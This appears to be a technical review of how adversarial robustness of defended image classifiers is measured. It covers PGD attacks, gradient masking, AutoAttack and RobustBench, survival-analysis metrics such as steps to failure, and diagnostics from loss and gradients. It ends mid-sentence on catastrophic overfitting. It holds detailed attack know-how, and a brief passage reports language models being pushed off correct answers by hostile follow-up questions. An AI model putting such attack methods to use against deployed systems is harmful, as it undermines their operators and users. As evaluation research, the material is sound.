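# Steps to failure and other per-step diagnostics for ranking the adversarial robustness of defended models

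## How an iterative gradient attack works and what it records

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep its outputs correct when someone alters the inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model. They search for a harmful change to each of several thousand test inputs and count the inputs for which the search finds none. The most common kind of search moves in small steps, and each step shows whether the model has already failed, how large its error is, and which direction the search is moving. Most evaluations keep only the final count and discard these readings. Per-step diagnostics are measures built from them. One of these, steps to failure, is the number of the first attack step after which the model's prediction is wrong, and it seems like a natural way to rank defended models.

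### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The standard example is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also lists malicious files that a malware classifier labels benign and advertisements that an ad-blocker mistakes for ordinary content. Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so evaluators use a directed search.

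A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Here the attacker's goal is to make the model give any wrong label. Its capability is set by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change it may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

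Most evaluations are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with an old principle from cryptography, that nobody should count on keeping the algorithm secret. They concede that small norm-bounded changes are a poor match for real attacks, but study them because a model that fails against these changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

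### The attack, one step at a time

The attack needs a number to push upward, and that number is the loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back inside the budget. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. For the ℓ∞ norm the update is

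$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the input after $t$ updates, $y$ the true label, $L$ the loss and α the step size, that is, how far one step moves the input. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1.

A toy example has an image of two pixels, (0.50, 0.30), and a model that chooses between two classes by the sign of a margin, $m = 5.1 - 10x_1 + 4x_2$. A positive margin gives the right class, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin starts at 1.3, so the image is a clean-correct sample, meaning an input that the model classifies correctly before any attack.

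Let ε be 0.10 and α be 0.025. The first pixel can then range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.20 to 0.40. Suppose the attack starts at a random point in that box, (0.58, 0.27). The gradient there is about (4.06, −1.62), so brightening the first pixel or darkening the second raises the loss. The attack keeps only the signs, (+1, −1), and moves each pixel by 0.025, to (0.605, 0.245). The first value is now outside the box, so the projection resets it to 0.60. That completes one step, and the model still classifies the input correctly by a small margin. On the next step, the first pixel stays at its limit, the second darkens again, and the margin turns negative.

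| Point in the run | Input | Margin | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.58, 0.27) | 0.38 | 0.52 | right |
| After step 1 | (0.60, 0.245) | 0.08 | 0.65 | right |
| After step 2 | (0.60, 0.22) | −0.02 | 0.70 | wrong |

Steps to failure is 2. Because this model is linear, its gradient never changes direction, so a single step of size ε from the original input would have reached the worst corner of the box. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. In deep networks, the gradient changes with the input, so the gradient at the original input is reliable only near that input, and PGD recomputes it at every step.

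The person running the attack chooses four settings, including the step size and the number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), which records PGD runs on small image classifiers, uses fairly typical values, with a step size of a quarter of ε and 20 steps (PGD-20). At that step size a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the budget in four steps, which leaves most of the 20 for searching within the budget. More steps do not always make the attack stronger. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss flattens out after a few iterations, often below the level that a better-tuned attack reaches.

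The other two settings are the random start and the number of restarts. A restart is another run from a different random point inside the budget, and the evaluator counts the input as broken if any run breaks it. How much restarts help depends on how uneven the loss is. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

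### Adversarial training

The same attack also supplies the leading defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the change δ that raises the current model's loss the most, and PGD approximates this search. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the resulting inputs. Implementations vary; Durgule, for instance, weights the loss on clean and attacked inputs equally. Most of the defended models in the rest of the comparison were trained with some version of this method, and a model trained at one budget may resist attacks poorly at a larger one.

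### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It estimates the share that stays correct under every change within the budget, which is NP-hard to compute exactly even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021, *RobustBench*).

The substitution errs in one direction only. A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists. A failed one proves nothing, as the toy run shows: had it stopped after one step, the tally would have listed the input as robust, although the box around it contained points that the model gets wrong. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at or above the true value, and it can only fall as attacks improve. (Certified robustness, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction, bounds the true value from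 below.)

The gap can be large. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. On the same model, Croce and Hein measured 18.50% with a set of standard attacks, and Croce and colleagues later measured 7.40% by giving one of those attacks 30 random restarts.

The stronger test lowers some models' robust accuracy more than others', which can change their ranking. In the tables of Croce and Hein, a defence called adversarial interpolation training had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under the stronger test, adversarial interpolation training ranked below that network, with 36.45% against 44.04%.

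### Gradient masking

Reversals of this kind often come from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attack while adversarial inputs still exist. Multiplying the toy model's margin by 1,000 is enough to cause this. The sign of the margin is the same everywhere, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial inputs. But the margin at the random start is now 380, the probability of the wrong class is about $e^{-380}$, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so the attack stays at its starting point for all 20 steps and the evaluator records the input as perfectly robust.

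Croce and Hein documented the same effect in a real defence, a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. The model still classified 79.67% of test inputs correctly under a version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss, which would have made it look almost immune. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they showed that dividing the model's raw class scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, restored the gradients and made PGD's result much more accurate.

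This is why Carlini and colleagues strongly emphasise adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. They consider an evaluation that only runs existing attacks at default settings to be of very limited use.

### What a run can store

Each PGD step already computes the model's output and the gradient, so keeping a record costs little beyond storage. Four readings are available after every update:

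- The prediction. The first wrong one gives steps to failure, counting the first update as step 1. (Durgule numbers the first update 0, so those figures need one added.) If the model is still right when the attack stops, the input is a censored sample: its steps to failure are unknown and may be infinite.
- The loss. Its values in order form the loss trajectory, which evaluators usually average over many inputs and plot.
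- The gradient. The cosine similarity between the input gradients of two successive steps is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the direction has not changed, near 0 when the new direction is unrelated to the old, and negative when the attack is doubling back. In the toy run it is always 1.
- The distance moved from the original input, in the norm of the threat model.

In the toy run, the perturbation had reached 0.10 when the model failed, but a change of about 0.093 to each pixel would have been enough. This smallest change that makes the model err is called the minimum perturbation, and finding it requires an attack designed for that purpose. Repeating an ordinary attack at many budgets and plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a related measure, the robustness–perturbation curve.

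Durgule computes robust accuracy from three restarts, keeping the worst result for each input, but records the per-step diagnostics from a single random start, on 3,000 samples per model that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Using a single start is a sensible way to get one clean path per input, but it means the diagnostics describe a somewhat weaker attack than the robust accuracy printed next to them.

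### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers usually use AutoAttack to avoid the problem of badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks with fixed settings: two variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that uses random search and no gradients. They run in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimal test for new defences, not a final one.

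RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. It excludes models with zero gradients, randomness, or an optimisation loop inside the model, because Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that works reliably on them. It also shows results from outside attacks when they find a lower robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 defended models on four tracks, including 98 on the main track, CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The top model on that track has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. In a copy of the leaderboard from late 2020, the best robust accuracy was 65.87%, and an undefended network scored 0.00%. The newest model Bunzel found dates from 2024, so progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled, or at least submissions have.

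Even the top entry's accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The entry uses the method from *MeanSparse* (2024). When Amini and colleagues built an adaptive attack against that method and tested it on a smaller network, accuracy fell further than under 50-step PGD, but the network still did clearly better with the method than without it.

### Three uses of a robustness measure

A robustness measure used only to compare methods in a paper has to rank them correctly. The ranking still holds if the attack overstates every model's robustness by about the same amount. Gradient masking is so damaging to these comparisons because it inflates the measured robustness of one model but not the other.

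A team deciding whether to release a model needs to know its actual level of robustness, under a threat model that resembles the attackers the team expects, and how much clean accuracy the defence sacrifices. Bunzel gives the example of a model with 84% clean accuracy, whose defence might have lowered accuracy by two points or ten. A two-point loss may be acceptable in return for the protection, but a ten-point loss could make the model unusable. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the average loss was 7.59 points compared with an undefended network of the same or a closely related design.

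Certifying a model against a fixed requirement doesn't depend on how other models did. Suppose a standard requires 90% robust accuracy at a stated budget. If an attack leaves only 85% of inputs correct, the model fails. A result of 95% doesn't show that the model passes, because a better attack might leave 80%.

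## What the number of steps to failure measures

In a linear model, steps to failure is the minimum perturbation divided by the step size, rounded up to a whole number. In a deep network, the count also includes any detours the attack makes. The minimum perturbation depends only on the model, but the detours also depend on how well the attack searches, so it helps to separate the two before ranking models by the count.

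### The count in a linear model

Take a classifier with margin $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is positive when the prediction is right, with one weight in $w$ for each pixel. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by at most $r$. The most harmful choice moves each pixel by the full $r$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. It reaches zero when

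$$r = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}$$

and this $r$ is the minimum perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. A PGD step is a smaller version of the same move. It shifts every pixel by α in the harmful direction and so takes $\alpha\|w\|_1$ off the margin. An attack that starts at the clean input therefore needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{r}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

steps, as long as $r$ is below ε. If $r$ is above ε, the attack never succeeds, however long it runs. (The formula ignores pixels that hit pure black or white. If $r$ is an exact multiple of α, the margin lands on zero and the count depends on how the code breaks ties.)

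The two-pixel model from earlier has a margin of 1.3 at the clean input and weights of −10 and 4, so $r$ is 1.3/14, or about 0.093. With α at 0.025, $r/\alpha$ is 3.7, so an attack from the clean input takes 4 steps. The earlier run took only 2 because its random start had cut the margin to 0.38.

The steepness of the loss doesn't enter the formula. Multiplying all the weights and the margin by ten leaves $r$ unchanged, and also the count, because the attack keeps only the gradient's signs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that signed steps make rapid progress even when gradients are small. This fails only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

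### Step size sets the resolution

Rounding up loses information, and the amount depends on α. In the table, the budget is 8/255 and the attack starts at the clean input.

| Minimum perturbation | Steps at α = 2/255 | Steps at α = 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1/255 | 2 | 7 |
| 3.9/255 | 2 | 8 |
| 4.1/255 | 3 | 9 |
| 8.5/255 | never fails | never fails |

At the larger step size, the inputs at 3.1/255 and 3.9/255 get the same count, although the second distance is about a quarter larger. The input at 4.1/255 is almost as close to failure as the one at 3.9/255, but its count is one step higher. Inputs that fail can get only four different counts at this setting.

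Rounding up matters less in an average over thousands of inputs, since it adds roughly half a step to each model's mean when the distances are well spread out. It affects a median more because the median moves in whole steps. Two models can both have a median of 2 while one is noticeably closer to failure on a typical input.

A smaller step size gives a finer measurement but needs a longer attack. At α = 0.5/255, a pixel takes 16 steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget and 32 to cross the whole allowed range. A 20-step attack from a random start could then end before reaching the worst point, even in a linear model, and the evaluator would wrongly record the input as surviving.

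### Why late failures need a change of direction

At Durgule's step size of ε/4, an attack on a linear model moves from the clean input to the worst corner of the box in four steps and stays there for the other 16. An input that has not failed by the fourth step therefore will not fail later in the attack.

A random start extends this limit to 8, because a pixel may start at the wrong edge and have to move 2ε. It also changes the counts of ordinary inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the helpful and harmful parts of a random start nearly cancel unless a few weights dominate, and the margin begins close to its clean value. But the values that started near the harmful edge reach their limit early and stop contributing, so each step lowers the margin by less than the one before. After $k$ steps, the margin has fallen by about $k/4 - k^2/64$ of the largest possible reduction.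 An input whose minimum perturbation is 0.9ε fails at step 4 from the clean input and typically at step 6 from a random start. The model is the same in both cases, so counts from papers with different starting rules aren't comparable.

The 8-step limit also applies to nonlinear models, as long as the signs of the gradient stay the same throughout the run. Every pixel then moves in one direction until it reaches the edge of its allowed range, which happens by step 8, so an input that is still classified correctly at step 8 stays that way. If an input first fails at step 9 or later, the gradient must have changed sign for at least one pixel.

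An attack that starts from the clean input can move a pixel by at most $k\alpha$ in $k$ steps, so no model can fail in fewer than $r/\alpha$ steps. At $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$, distance can account for at most 4 steps. If an input fails at step 15, at least 11 of those steps come from the attack changing direction.

It is less clear what a long detour implies about robustness. The model may have very few adversarial inputs inside the box, which makes them hard to find. Or it may have many, but a loss surface uneven enough to send this particular attack back and forth between the same few points. The step count is the same in both cases. Some adversarial training methods use the least number of PGD steps to failure as a proxy for an input's distance from the decision boundary, which is reliable only when the detours are short.

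### Step counts as survival data

Steps-to-failure data has the same form as data from a clinical trial that follows patients until they die or the study ends. The censored samples correspond to patients still alive at the end. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles such data.

Let $K$ be an input's steps to failure and $T$ the last step of the attack. The survival curve is

$$S(t) = \Pr(K > t)$$

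or, in practice, the share of clean-correct samples that the model still classifies correctly after each of the first $t$ steps. It starts at 1 and can only fall. Patients leave a clinical trial at different times, so statisticians need a special estimator to draw the curve. In a PGD evaluation all the censored samples leave together at step $T$, so simple counting is enough.

A related quantity is the hazard, $h(t)$, which is the share of the inputs still standing before step $t$ that fail at that step. The two are linked by

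$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(u)\big)$$

If the hazard is still 3% near the end of the run, meaning that 3% of the remaining inputs fail at each of the last few steps, the evaluator stopped too early and a longer attack would probably break more. A hazard of zero is less informative, because the attack may be stuck.

Unlike medical patients, who all die eventually, an input with no adversarial example inside its box never fails. For such an input $K$ is infinite, so the survival curve levels off above zero. The true mean number of steps to failure is therefore infinite for any model with even one such input.

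### The last point on the curve is robust accuracy

The end of the curve, $S(T)$, is the share of clean-correct samples that survived the whole attack. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the robust accuracy over all samples for that single run. For example, a model with 84% clean accuracy and $S(20) = 0.55$ has a robust accuracy of 46.2%.

The match is exact only if the evaluator counts an input as broken when any step produced an error. Some code checks only the final point, so it misses attacks that cross the decision boundary and then step back. Published robust accuracy also often uses the worst of several restarts, which can lower it but not raise it.

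Each earlier point on the survival curve is also a robust accuracy. For example, $S(5)$ is the robust accuracy under a 5-step attack with the same step size and starting point. Any summary of the step counts therefore summarizes robust accuracies for attacks of increasing length. If model A has more survivors at step 20 than model B, its average or median step count will often be higher too, but this agreement doesn't independently confirm that A is more robust.

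Step counts add information when two models have similar values of $S(20)$ but different curves before step 20. Whether the difference matters depends on the attacker. A white-box attacker who can run 5 steps can nearly always run 20, so a model that delays failure from step 3 to step 12 offers little protection. The delay is worth more if each step uses a lot of the attacker's resources.

### Averaging the counts

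Suppose an evaluator runs PGD-20 on two hypothetical models, using 100 inputs for each that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Model A fails on 40 inputs at step 2 and 20 at step 4, and the other 40 survive. Model B fails on 30 at step 6, 30 at step 8 and 20 at step 12, and the other 20 survive. The last row of the table assumes a 50-step attack would break no additional inputs in either model.

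| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct after step 4 | 40% | 100% |
| Still correct after step 8 | 40% | 40% |
| Still correct after step 20 | 40% | 20% |
| Mean count, leaving out survivors | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Median count | 4 | 8 |
| Restricted mean up to step 20 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Restricted mean up to step 50 | 21.6 | 16.6 |

Model A has twice as many survivors, so it is the more robust model, judged by this attack alone. But the mean that leaves out survivors is three times as high for Model B. This mean discards the inputs on which a model did best, and it discards more of them the better the model is. It can even fall when a model improves. If better training let Model B withstand the attack on the 20 inputs where it now fails at step 12, its robust accuracy would double to 40%, but the mean count of the failures would drop from 8.3 to 7.0.

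The median handles censoring properly, because the evaluator only needs to know that the survivors' counts are above it. It still favours Model B here, because it records when half the inputs had failed and doesn't reflect how many survived after that. For strong models it often doesn't exist. The top model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, for instance, keeps about 80% of its clean-correct samples under AutoAttack. Its median steps to failure would be "more than 20", and so would that of any competitor that keeps more than half its samples.

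The restricted mean gives each survivor a count of $T$ and then averages over all inputs. In symbols it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(K, T)] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} S(t)$$

which is the area under the survival curve up to step $T$. Code that stores 20 for every survivor and takes the average is computing this, whether or not its author meant to. It uses every input, but its value depends on where the evaluator stops. In the example the two models tie at a cutoff of 25 steps. Model B leads at any shorter cutoff that lets it get ahead at all, and Model A leads at any longer one. A ranking that reverses when the evaluator pays for a longer run is a poor basis for choosing between models.

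Plotting the two curves avoids the problem by showing that Model B is ahead from step 2 to step 7, the two are level from step 8 to step 11, and Model A is ahead from step 12 onwards. If one curve lies above the other at every step, neither the median nor the restricted mean can reverse the ranking, so either is an adequate summary. When the curves cross, the evaluator has to decide which part matters, which for most security purposes is the end of the curves.

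### Processor time as a measure of survival

The most developed use of survival analysis on attacked image classifiers measures something other than steps. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, borrowed accelerated failure time models from engineering, where manufacturers expose parts to heat or vibration to make them fail sooner. These models assume that each factor stretches or compresses the time axis of a baseline survival curve:

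$$S_\theta(t) = S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\phi_\theta(x)}\right), \qquad \phi_\theta(x) = \exp(\theta_1x_1 + \dots + \theta_px_p)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_p$ are the factors, such as the amount of noise or the number of layers, and the fit estimates their weights θ. If a change doubles φ, the model's survival probability at 10 seconds equals the baseline's at 5 seconds.

The time $t$ is processor time. Meyers and colleagues attacked 100 images at once and divided the time for the whole batch by 100, so all 100 images share one time. They took the number of failures from the accuracy after the attack, and there is no record of the step at which each image failed. Meyers defines survival time in his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), as how long a system works correctly before it fails. Processor time per image is a rather loose estimate of that, since it includes any time the attack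 spends on images it has already broken and on images it never breaks.

The experiments covered five sizes of ResNet, a common image network, from 18 layers to 152, on three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The six attacks included the fast gradient method, PGD and a black-box attack called HopSkipJump. Most of the attacks, including PGD, ran for at most ten iterations. The four defences were adding noise to the training images, adding noise during prediction, withholding low-confidence predictions, and reducing the numerical precision of the inputs. Meyers and colleagues left out adversarial training, the leading defence, because it takes too long to run.

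No defence consistently beat the undefended network, and every configuration did very badly against the fast gradient method and PGD. Deeper networks survived longer. In the fitted model, this was mainly due to the time a network takes to answer a query, and the number of layers mattered less. Meyers and colleagues concluded that the gain came more from slowness than from any inherent robustness. That seems right, and it shows a problem with measuring survival in units of time. Two networks that both fail at step 3 would have survival times of 30 and 120 milliseconds if one took 10 milliseconds per step and the other took 40.

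Their preferred fit, a Weibull curve, had a concordance of 0.92 on both the fitted data and the held-out data. Concordance measures how well a model ranks cases by survival, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. This high score is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the factors included the type of attack and the network's query time, and those two alone should predict much of how long an attack runs.

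A follow-up, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), shows the difference between time and steps more clearly. It tested one network on three types of graphics processor, using only the fast gradient method. That attack takes a single step, so every failure would have a step count of 1 and every other input would be censored. Failures therefore varied only in clock time, not in step count. In the fitted model, query time was nearly as important as the amount of noise, and estimated survival time was about 20% longer on the cheapest processor, Nvidia's L4, than on the V100.

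Meyers and colleagues interpret the L4 result as a sign of greater robustness and note that they had accounted for query time separately. But accuracy under attack hardly differed between the processors, and on all three datasets it fell to about the level of random guessing. The L4 runs also varied the precision of the input images, so the effect of the hardware is harder to isolate. On this evidence, choosing the L4 for security would be a mistake, though its price is a good reason to buy it.

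Their work also shows how misleading a mean can be. The paper's first version, *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), fitted several curves to the same CIFAR-100 data. The Weibull and log-normal curves fitted about equally well and gave similar median survival times, 79 and 73, but their means were 578 and 4,737. Most of each mean comes from the far end of the curve, where the assumed shape matters more than the observations. The later papers calculate the mean only up to the last observed time, which gives a restricted mean.

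The curve families also assume that survival eventually falls to zero. This is reasonable for undefended networks under budgets as large as one standard deviation of the data, the largest that Meyers and colleagues tested. It is wrong for an adversarially trained network at 8/255, where many inputs may have no adversarial example. Applying the same models to PGD step counts would require a version that allows a share of inputs to never fail.

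Meyers and colleagues argue that their method needs few samples because its precision comes from the resolution of the timing. This can't be right for the share of inputs that fail. With 100 attacked images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and measuring time more finely doesn't reduce it.

Processor time is more useful as a measure of the attacker's effort. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when an attack on it takes little enough computation to be practical. Meyers and colleagues apply this idea to models with their TRASH score, which is training time per sample divided by expected survival time. A score above 1 means that training on a sample takes longer than attacking one, and they would discard such a model. Unlike a step count, the ratio compares the defender's effort with the attacker's. But it rises with training time, so an adversarially trained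 model could get a worse score than an undefended one while resisting far more attacks.

Survival analysis has since been applied to language models, with time measured in conversation turns, a unit much closer to an attack step. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) counted the turns until each of nine models first abandoned an initially correct answer under hostile follow-up questions. They recorded failure turns separately for each conversation and treated a conversation as censored if the model kept its answer for all eight turns. When the median was beyond the last turn, they reported it as a lower bound, such as "8.0+".

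## What the loss and the gradient direction show during an attack

Unlike steps to failure, the loss and the gradient can be measured for every input, including those that survive the attack. But they describe the loss surface that the attack climbs, and robustness depends on the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

### Reading a loss trajectory

While the loss is roughly linear in the input and no pixel has reached its perturbation limit, each PGD step raises the loss by about $\alpha\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. A fast early rise therefore means that the loss is steep near the input, which is typical of undefended models.

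A slow rise in the loss is harder to interpret, because a very confident model also produces one. In a two-class model, cross-entropy is 0.000006 when the margin is 12 and still only 0.0025 after the attack cuts the margin to 6. The loss curve looks flat even when the attack is halfway to the boundary, then climbs steeply.

A plateau means that this attack has stopped making progress. It may have found the point with the highest loss in the box, or it may be stuck at a local maximum. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the second case. On one image, ordinary PGD had almost stopped climbing by step 14 and had still not broken the model at step 50, so the image counts as a survivor under that attack. A version with momentum and a searched step size kept climbing and broke the model at step 15.

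A jagged loss curve usually means that the step size is too large for the curvature. The attack jumps over a ridge in the loss, and the next gradient points back the way it came. A smaller step might reach a higher loss. Models with random components also give jagged curves, since their loss varies even when the input stays the same. Averaging over inputs hides the zigzags because they occur at different steps for different inputs, so it helps to plot some individual curves as well as the mean.

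A loss that falls on the first step is a more specific warning. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training inputs whose loss falls after a one-step attack that should raise it. A few of these inputs appear before the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

### Loss levels depend on the scale of the logits

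A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Two other readings compare the true class with its strongest rival. The logit margin is

$$M = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

and the probability margin is

$$P = p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j$$

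In the table, Model B is Model A with all its logits multiplied by 10. The true class comes first.

| Input and model | Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Probability margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, A | (2, 1) | 0.313 | 1 | 0.46 | right |
| Clean, B | (20, 10) | 0.000045 | 10 | 0.9999 | right |
| Attacked, A | (1, 1.5) | 0.974 | −0.5 | −0.24 | wrong |
| Attacked, B | (10, 15) | 5.007 | −5 | −0.99 | wrong |

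The models make the same predictions, so they are equally robust, but B's loss is about 7,000 times lower than A's on the clean image and five times higher on the attacked one. Someone comparing their loss curves could therefore conclude that B is stronger by looking at the start of the attack, or weaker by looking at the end.

With two classes, the loss at the decision boundary is always log 2, or about 0.69. With ten classes, it can be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.30, depending on how much probability goes to the eight classes other than the two tied at the boundary. A loss of 1.5 on a ten-class problem can therefore occur with either a right or a wrong prediction.

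Ordinary training choices change the logit scale. For instance, label smoothing trains a model on softened labels, which discourages very large logits. Logit scale is also a problem in published defences, and an attack that rescales the logits exposed it in one called GAIRAT.

Both margins are positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Scaling the logits changes the margins' sizes but not their signs. The logit margin grows in proportion to the logits. The probability margin stays between −1 and 1, but multiplying the logits by 10 pushes it towards one end of that range. For two classes it equals $\tanh(M/2)$, where $M$ is the logit margin, so it is almost the same for logit margins of 10 and 20.

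Wang and colleagues prefer the probability margin because average logit distances can differ greatly between classes. That is a good reason to use it to compare inputs within one model, but it doesn't make margins comparable between models. Wang and colleagues also describe the margin as independent of the attack's path, which is true only at the clean input, where there is no attack. After an attack, the margin depends on where the attack ended, so a weak attack makes it look better.

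AutoAttack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists it as the difference of logits ratio. It divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by 10 leaves it unchanged. The sign is reversed because the attack works by raising the loss. The drawback is that the result also depends on the third class, which may have little to do with how close the boundary is.

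### Gradient alignment

With $g_t$ as the input gradient at step $t$ of the attack, the formula for gradient alignment is

$$\cos(g_t, g_{t+1}) = \frac{g_t \cdot g_{t+1}}{\|g_t\|_2\,\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and the current gradient is (3, 4), so the attack brightens both. The table shows three possible next gradients, each of length 5.

| Next gradient | Calculation | Alignment | Next move |
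|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (12 + 12)/25 | 0.96 | brightens both again |
| (4, −3) | (12 − 12)/25 | 0 | brightens the first, darkens the second |
| (−4, −3) | (−12 − 12)/25 | −0.96 | darkens both, undoing the last step |

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so alignment doesn't exactly measure how much the attack's steps change. If the gradient changes from (3, 4) to (100, 1), alignment is only 0.61, but the next step is the same as the last. If it changes from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), alignment is 0.9998, but the step reverses direction on one of the two pixels. Real images have many pixels with gradients close to zero, so an attack can keep reversing direction on many of them while alignment stays high.

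Alignment depends less on the logit scale than the loss does. Xie and colleagues write out the gradient of cross-entropy, and with two classes it reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_y)(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the length of this vector but not its direction. With more classes, the gradient is a sum over all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger logits shift the weight towards the strongest rival, which can change the direction a little.

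### A nearly linear surface can be near the boundary or far from it

Alignment near 1 suggests that the loss surface is close to linear along the attack's path, but it also occurs when every pixel has reached its limit. The input then stops changing, so successive gradients are identical however curved the surface is. A late rise in alignment is therefore weak evidence of linearity.

Linearity doesn't determine how far away the boundary is, although it makes the attack easy to run, since one step is enough, and the result easy to trust. The earlier two-pixel model had the margin $5.1 - 10x_1 + 4x_2$ and a minimum perturbation of 0.093 at the clean image. Changing 5.1 to 6.5 raises the minimum perturbation to 0.193. Both models have the same margin gradient, and alignment is 1 throughout, but at a budget of 0.10 the attack always breaks the first model on this image and never breaks the second.

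What linearity does allow is an estimate of the distance. The formula for the minimum perturbation in a linear model carries over as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{M(x)}{\|\nabla_x M(x)\|_1}$$

with the smallest value over all rival classes when there are more than two. As in the linear case, the logit scale cancels. High alignment is a reason to take the estimate seriously, and low alignment is a reason to distrust it. This seems a better use for alignment than ranking models by it. The measured values vary widely even among defended models (Durgule's two adversarially trained networks averaged 0.758 and 0.198 at the first step).

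### Catastrophic overfitting

The best-known evidence linking gradient direction to robustness comes from training. PGD makes adversarial training slow, so researchers have tried training on one-step attacks instead. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. They measured a different cosine, which they also called gradient alignment. It compares the gradient at the clean input $x$ with the gradient at a random point in the box:

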